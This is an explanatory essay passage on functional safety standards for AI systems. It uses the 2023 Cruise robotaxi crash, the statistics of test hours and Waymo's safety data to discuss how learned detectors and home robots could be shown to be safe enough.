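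The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers the use of AI where safety depends on it. It informs designers but does not set requirements. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

The report distinguishes protective functions that use AI, such as the person detector, from conventional ones that guard AI-controlled equipment. The limiter that keeps a home robot's arm below a fixed speed is a conventional one. The report also covers AI tools that help engineers develop protective functions.

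The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition, gives an example classification scheme with two scales. The first, usage level, describes how the AI can affect safety. Its letters run in the opposite direction to the software classes, because people rely on Level A AI for safety but do not rely on Class A software for it. The table's examples apply the levels to robots.

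| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but makes no automated decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for the stopping function |
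| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool that helps develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A policy that often makes a limiter intervene |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A music player on a separate computer |

The second scale is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to show that the AI is safe enough. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For Class III, no sufficient methods are known.

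Different parts of one system can have different technology classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's calculations can be Class I because engineers can review them like other code. The trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

At Levels A1 to C, the scheme has no adequate set of methods for Class III technology. At Level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Only Level D allows the AI to keep learning while in use. A robot policy that kept learning in the owner's kitchen would therefore have to be completely separate from anything that protects people.

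If the learned person detector stops the arm and nothing else protects people, its usage level is A1. Its technology class is probably II, because engineers can define its task, label test images and add cameras or a motion detector. But the manufacturer has to show that these measures reduce the risk enough, and the Fraunhofer results do not show this yet.

If light barriers already provide the necessary protection, the same network could be Level C. In the report, this level covers AI that further reduces a risk but whose failure is not critical. As with the software classes, the level depends on what else protects people.

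A general home-robot policy is probably Class III, because no known set of tests covers everything it might do with the objects in a home. If people rely on it to choose the right medicine, it is Level A1, and the scheme includes no way to make it safe enough. A policy that only folded towels might be Class II, because engineers could test a much larger share of its possible actions.

A policy with a limiter around it can still be Level C rather than Level D. The report's example for Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a policy that keeps moving the robot too fast makes the limiter act more often. At Level C, there would still be no adequate set of methods for a Class III policy.

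The manufacturer could argue for Level D by designing the limiter to withstand the worst possible command at every moment. The number of dangerous commands would then not affect whether the limiter worked. This argument is convincing for speed and force, but not for choosing medicine.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition says that a supervising function may not be feasible when the AI's decisions are very complex. A human supervisor can also add risks. In the edition's example, a driver does not notice black ice, wonders why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

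### From guidance to requirements

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. That month, Kurzidem and colleagues described the series as the most promising upcoming standard but not yet usable.

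The main change from TR 5469 is Part 1, which sets requirements. TR 5469 only gives advice, whereas a manufacturer that claims to comply with the new specification would have to meet its requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 also extends the scope beyond AI tools that help design protective functions to include tools that verify them, and it includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. BSI describes the same scope for the examples in Part 3. The Part 2 proposal does not set a maximum miss rate or a required number of test images.

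The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex I lists machinery with a serious inherent risk. According to a summary on the press portal PresseBox, the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behavior". An independent assessor, called a notified body, must take part in approving such products, for example by examining a sample of the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

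It is unclear whether this rule covers a detector whose weights stay fixed after sale, because its behaviour developed through machine learning but no longer changes. A narrow reading of "self-evolving" would exclude it, even though a fixed network can miss people too. The rule also covers only learning systems that ensure safety functions, so it may not cover a policy whose actions are constrained by an adequate conventional limiter.

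### Testing without a complete specification

The case for extending functional safety to learned components starts with the weaknesses of fences and laser barriers. Technický týdeník reports that technicians sometimes bypass the electromagnetic locks on safety fences, so machines run with people inside. Laser barriers may stop production because of a passing cart or a drop of water. The article promotes Invanta's sensor, but these are plausible reasons why a detector that occasionally misses someone could still prevent more injuries than a fence.

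Functional safety has expanded before. According to ISO/IEC, engineers shifted their focus from random hardware failures to systematic ones as software took over protective functions. Extending the discipline to learned detectors would give their makers a required level, a defined reaction and rules for changes, instead of leaving each company to decide what is safe enough.

Critics can object that a trained network has no specification to verify it against. A tester could check the washing machine's door lock at 50 and 51 r/min because its design specified the limit. Nobody can write a similar rule that covers every way a person can look in an image. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, the choice of training data replaces the formal specification.

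If nobody in the training images wears a fire protection suit, the network may never learn to detect people who wear one. If the test images come from the same recordings, they will not show anyone in a suit either, and the network could pass with no misses despite this dangerous gap.

Retraining the network with images of people in suits may also change how it responds to people in ordinary clothes. Engineers cannot test the correction separately, as they could test a change to a self-contained module.

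The objection is only partly right for the person detector. The requirement to stop the arm when a person enters the zone does not depend on the training data. Someone tying a shoe is still a person, so failing to detect them is an error even if no training image shows that pose.

Engineers can also describe the conditions in which the detector has to work before they collect any images. Kurzidem and colleagues list lighting, dust, background structures and people's movements, including limbs that move at up to 2 metres a second. The technical report then suggests checking the test data against the hazard analysis with questions such as these:

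- Do the data include every dangerous situation that the analysis identified?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations of each situation?
- Are there enough different examples?
- Do the results stay the same under small changes that should not matter?

To test whether the detector recognises someone tying a shoe, the tester would need images with different people, clothes, lighting and camera angles. A small amount of image noise should not make the detector miss the person. Kurzidem and colleagues give an example requirement that noise below a set strength may add no more than 0.01 per cent new errors.

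The list of situations also has to suit the place where the detector is used. IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people, states that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands, according to BSI. A detector trained on factory workers might miss a toddler on a kitchen floor or someone with a walking frame.

These methods cannot prove that the detector will recognise every person, but they give the tester a correct answer to check the detector against in each new case. The tester has no such answer for many of a general home robot's tasks.

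## Automated driving and hazards without a fault

Like the detector beside the robot arm, a driverless taxi has to detect people, but it also has to decide how to respond to them. On 2 October 2023, a taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Investigators found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

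### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single sequence of events. The times below count from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing ahead, against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
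| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the one beside it |
| −4.7 | She stops there because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi, now at 31 km/h, starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her |
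| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 12 km/h with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that its wheel speeds do not match and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the object's recorded position just before contact. Its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the taxi classified a frontal impact as a side impact. It then tried to pull over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so it drove on to look for a place to stop.

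The dragging ended because the pedestrian's body kept one wheel from turning normally. Software that monitors the car for malfunctions detected the abnormal wheel motion and stopped the car, which limited the harm even though the car had no fault. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the taxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan and could have slowed down in response to the danger in the next lane. Koopman has the better case on the published figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.1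 seconds before the last moment for braking. A computer can react in much less time than that, but only if it has been programmed or trained to treat a collision in the next lane as a hazard.

Koopman also criticises the taxi for speeding up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its own lane. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the taxi arrived. But California's traffic code requires drivers to take care and slow down for someone on a crossing, and a slower taxi would have had more time to react to what happened next.

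### Hardware, perception and action

Separating the parts of the system shows where the dragging came from:

| Part | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Exponent found no failed sensor, computer, brake or other actuator |
| Perception | The taxi lost track of the pedestrian, put the impact on the wrong side and misjudged which lane it was in |
| Action | It pulled over, as its design prescribed after a side impact of this kind |

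The Class B and Class C self-tests would have passed throughout. A second identical computer would have received the same sensor data and pulled over too. The rule for choosing the action also worked as designed, and moving a damaged car out of traffic is often sensible.

A camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving again. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for their help would have been justified after any detected collision.

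The mislabelled map is harder to classify because wrong data stored in advance looks like an ordinary systematic fault, yet Exponent lists the map as a contributing factor and reports no software fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), however, treats the collision software as defective in all 950 vehicles that had it. An engineer looking for a deviation from the design and a regulator looking for a danger to the public can therefore disagree about whether the same program is defective.

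### Two standards for road vehicles

Car makers divide such problems between two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random hardware faults and systematic faults. It assumes the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) covers cases where that assumption is wrong. Its introduction assigns the main causes of harm as follows. The examples are illustrative.

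| Cause | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the electronics or software | ISO 26262 | A wheel sensor fails |
| Functional insufficiency, including in AI | ISO 21448 | Lidar cannot see someone lying against the bumper |
| Foreseeable misuse | Both | A driver falls asleep while using a driving assistant |
| Attack on the vehicle's security | ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone sends the car false commands |
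| The sensor technology itself | Specific standards | A laser injures someone's eye |

ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. A specification is insufficient if, for example, it leaves out an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either one leads to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. In the Cruise crash, the performance insufficiency was the lidar's poor view of the area near the ground and close to the taxi, and the triggering condition was a person in that area. The specification also arguably lacked a rule for collisions in which the taxi could not be sure where the person was.

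The robot that put a plastic bowl on a hot hob fits the same scheme. Its cameras could not measure heat, which is a performance insufficiency. Its requirement to use any free surface did not exclude hot ones, which is an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition was a ring that looked dark although someone had left it on.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different measures. A code review can find an eight-bit variable that is too small to hold the drum's speed, but discovering that a lidar cannot detect a person under the bumper requires studying situations on the road.

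Misuse can also be a triggering condition. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, which ISO calls direct misuse, the car may miss a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the result of dangerous behaviour worse without causing the behaviour, as when a driver who should be supervising falls asleep. An owner might misuse a home robot directly by telling it to carry a pan that is too heavy, or indirectly by leaving a toddler with it when an adult is supposed to supervise the robot. ISO excludes deliberate alterations to the system and attempts to cause harm with it.

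### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For Cruise before the crash, the four groups might have included these:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The taxi follows a bus at a safe distance | Someone crosses with a large mirror, and the taxi brakes correctly |
| **Hazardous** | A child runs out from behind a parked van | A car in the next lane throws a pedestrian in front of the taxi |

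The developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as they can. The clauses of the standard lead them through these steps:

1. They specify what the function does and under which conditions it may operate.
2. They identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable. It could be one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics.
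3. They look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. They change the system, restrict its use, or give control to a person in some situations.
5. They test the known scenarios, creating the triggering conditions on purpose.
6. They look for unknown scenarios, for example through long test drives and simulation.
7. They decide whether to release the function, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

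An acceptance criterion needs a validation target, the test result that would show the developers have met the criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour.

The third step depends on what the developers are willing to consider. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the expectation that the taxi should track the pedestrian in such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but a broader description, such as "a person is under or against the car and the sensors cannot see them", also covers someone who trips at the kerb or a child who crawls after a ball. Developers who start from this description can test the car with a dummy under the bumper without foreseeing how a person might get there.

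Monitoring moved the Cruise scenario from unknown to known, but only after a pedestrian was seriously injured. Over three weeks, the company searched its past driving data and ran simulations to find situations in which the taxi would again pull over by mistake. It then changed the software so that a taxi in the same situation would stay where it was.

ISO 21448 compares a vehicle's "minimal risk condition", which an automated car enters when it cannot complete its trip, to the safe state in functional safety. Cars commonly reach it by pulling over. The robot arm with a pan of hot oil could cause harm by stopping, whereas the taxi caused harm by moving again after it had stopped. In both cases, the safe state depends on where people are, so a system without that information may choose the wrong one.

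### AI and the safety case

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI in cars. It covers malfunctions and functional insufficiencies of AI systems and has clauses on training data, testing and operation. One clause covers retraining a model, validating and approving it again, and sending it back to the vehicles. It applies even where ISO 21448 does not, for instance to AI that only adjusts an engine.

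ISO explains that detailed requirements are not possible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document therefore relies on an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the AI in a particular project is safe enough. It leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle. It adapts much of its framework from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 but does not use that report's classes.

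The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020 for autonomous products with no human driver, builds on the same idea. It requires a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a driverless taxi, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** After a collision, the taxi does not move while a person may be under it.
- **Argument:** It stays still until its sensors show that the area is clear or a remote assistant has checked the cameras.
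- **Evidence:** Tests with dummies in various positions, records of past collisions, and measurements of how well the sensors cover the ground near the car.

An assessor would ask what could make the claim false. The lidar's poor view close to the bumper would be an obvious weakness in the Cruise design. The manufacturer also has to measure whether its claims hold in operation. For example, it could count how often the taxi loses track of a person within a few metres, which would probably reveal a problem long before anyone was trapped under a car.

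UL 4600 does not set a maximum accident rate or a list of tests to pass. This makes it suitable for new technology, but a well-written safety argument can rest on weak evidence, so a lot depends on the assessor. Annex R of the appliance standard depends less on the assessor, since two test houses will mostly agree about whether a March test finds a stuck bit.

### Three million hours without a failure

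Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by testing alone that its robot behaves dangerously less than once per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). That rate is the upper limit for PL d, though a PL covers only failures of a protective function.

If dangerous events occur at random with a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). For 95 per cent confidence that a robot's rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the test must be long enough that a robot with exactly that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing it without a dangerous event. Setting e^(−*λT*) = 0.05 gives *λT* = 3.0, so *T* is about 3 million hours. The 3/*T* rule applied earlier to the burner control comes from the same calculation. One robot would have to run continuously for 342 years, while a thousand robots working two hours a day would take a little over four years.

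Those figures assume that nothing goes wrong. If one dangerous event occurs, the total rises to 4.7 million hours, and if two occur, to 6.3 million. The calculation also depends on several other assumptions:

- The rate stays constant. A robot that becomes more dangerous as its gripper wears would do better in a short test than in a long life.
- The test resembles real use. Hours in a tidy laboratory kitchen say little about a home with children and pets.
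- The events are independent. If a thousand robots with the same weights work in nearly identical kitchens, they mostly repeat the same test.
- Someone notices every dangerous event. If people recognise only half of them, the manufacturer needs 6 million hours.
- The robot does not change during the test.

Cruise's vehicles had driven over five million miles before the crash. The company later estimated that, with the same software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At one such collision per 10 million miles, the chance of driving five million miles without one is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, and at one per 100 million miles it is 95 per cent. Cruise would have needed to drive 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that they happened less than once in 100 million miles.

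Test drives are therefore a poor way to find a rare hazard, although a single test with a dummy under the bumper might have revealed this one. Long tests are more useful for estimating the total risk from scenarios that nobody has thought of.

### What an update does to the evidence

A software update can make earlier test hours irrelevant. In another recall, Cruise reported that one of its taxis had wrongly predicted how a bus would move, braked too late and run into the back of it. Cruise had introduced the part of the software responsible in a release on 12 January 2023, so the miles its fleet had driven before that date provided no evidence about this error. Another update removed the error in March.

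On the strictest view, the count of operating hours restarts with every new version. Suppose 10,000 home robots work two hours a day and receive new weights every 30 days. Each version accumulates 600,000 hours, enough to show at best a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is five times the target. By the time the manufacturer has this result, a new version has already replaced the one it applies to.

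This is too strict for many updates. If the manufacturer changes only the robot's voice and has separated that software from the rest, the old evidence should still count. The case for counting it is much weaker for a retrained policy, because a change made to improve one task can affect any other. The manufacturer can repeat its tests of known scenarios within days, but not three million hours of ordinary use.

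### Results from Waymo's fleet

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to be compared directly with human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported on more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 18 million hours of driving.

| Type of crash | Fewer than with human drivers |
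|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo calculates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares this with the number its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. For crashes causing any injury, the difference was 841, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. The results have also been stable. Waymo's earlier journal study, covering 56.7 million miles, found a 92 per cent reduction for pedestrians.

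Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers takes some care, because drivers do not report every minor collision to the police, whereas a driverless car records all of its own. Waymo has suggested comparing only the kinds of collision that human drivers would typically report. For comparisons between driverless systems, it lists other variables to account for, including road type, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. The human benchmarks cover surface streets but not motorways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

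The evidence is thinner for the worst crashes. Up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94 per cent, which implies about 50 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82 and 99 per cent, though even 82 per cent would be a large improvement. Deaths can barely be compared yet, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, or about three in the distance Waymo has covered.

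The figures are also averages over many software versions, and they apply to one company, so Cruise could not have used them to show that its own cars were safe. A good average does not show that a particular hazard is under control, because a fleet could injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still include a car that would keep driving with someone underneath it. ISO 21448 addresses this by requiring developers to evaluate known hazardous scenarios as well as the remaining risk from unknown ones.

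### From streets to homes

ISO 21448's method would work for a home robot with few changes, but the statistical evidence is much harder to transfer. A manufacturer can describe where the robot may operate, list hazardous scenes, work out what could trigger them and test the robot in those situations. Benchmarks such as the simulated tabletop with a lit burner already cover part of this process.

An automated taxi has one task, so most of its miles provide evidence about how it will handle the next one. A home robot has many tasks, and the hours it spends folding towels provide no evidence about fire. It might spend only 1 per cent of its time near a hot hob. At that rate, a fleet would need 300 million hours of ordinary use to collect three million hours near one. That would take 10,000 robots, each working two hours a day, about 41 years.

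Driving also has written traffic laws and a measured human baseline. Koopman could compare the taxi's behaviour on the crossing with a sentence in California law. No law states how far a robot must keep a bowl from a hob, or whether it may leave scissors on a low table. Fire services count kitchen fires, but nobody records how many hours people spend tidying or how often they put plastic on something hot and notice in time. It is therefore hard to express "safer than a person" as a numerical acceptance criterion.

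Some hazards are less severe with home robots because they are smaller than cars. A 1,700 kg car at 30 km/h has about 59,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 30 joules for a 60 kg robot moving at one metre a second. A robot manufacturer could reasonably accept more frequent light bumps than a taxi company could. But a fire or the wrong medicine can kill someone however slowly the robot moves, so these hazards need criteria as strict as those for a car.

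Incidents on the road are also more likely to reach a regulator. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and two such reports involving pedestrians helped prompt its investigation of Cruise. Even this system depends on honest and complete reports, and according to Koopman, Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. In a kitchen there may be no witness, no police report and no duty to report every accident. American appliance makers have to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but an owner who throws away a melted bowl may never tell the manufacturer.

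The robot could report such events itself, but its cameras record the inside of people's homes. A manufacturer could limit the intrusion by storing only certain events, such as an unexpected contact or an object set down on a surface above 60 °C, and asking the owner before sending any images. This would miss hazards the robot cannot detect, including bringing medicine to the wrong person.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply only to road vehicles in series production, so a robot maker would have to adopt them voluntarily. ISO listed ISO 21448 as due for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. Similar requirements for robots could come through ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, which is not limited to one industry. The committee drafting IEC 63682 for household robots could also require manufacturers to look for triggering conditions and monitor robots after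 sale, since its draft already covers reasonably foreseeable hazards.
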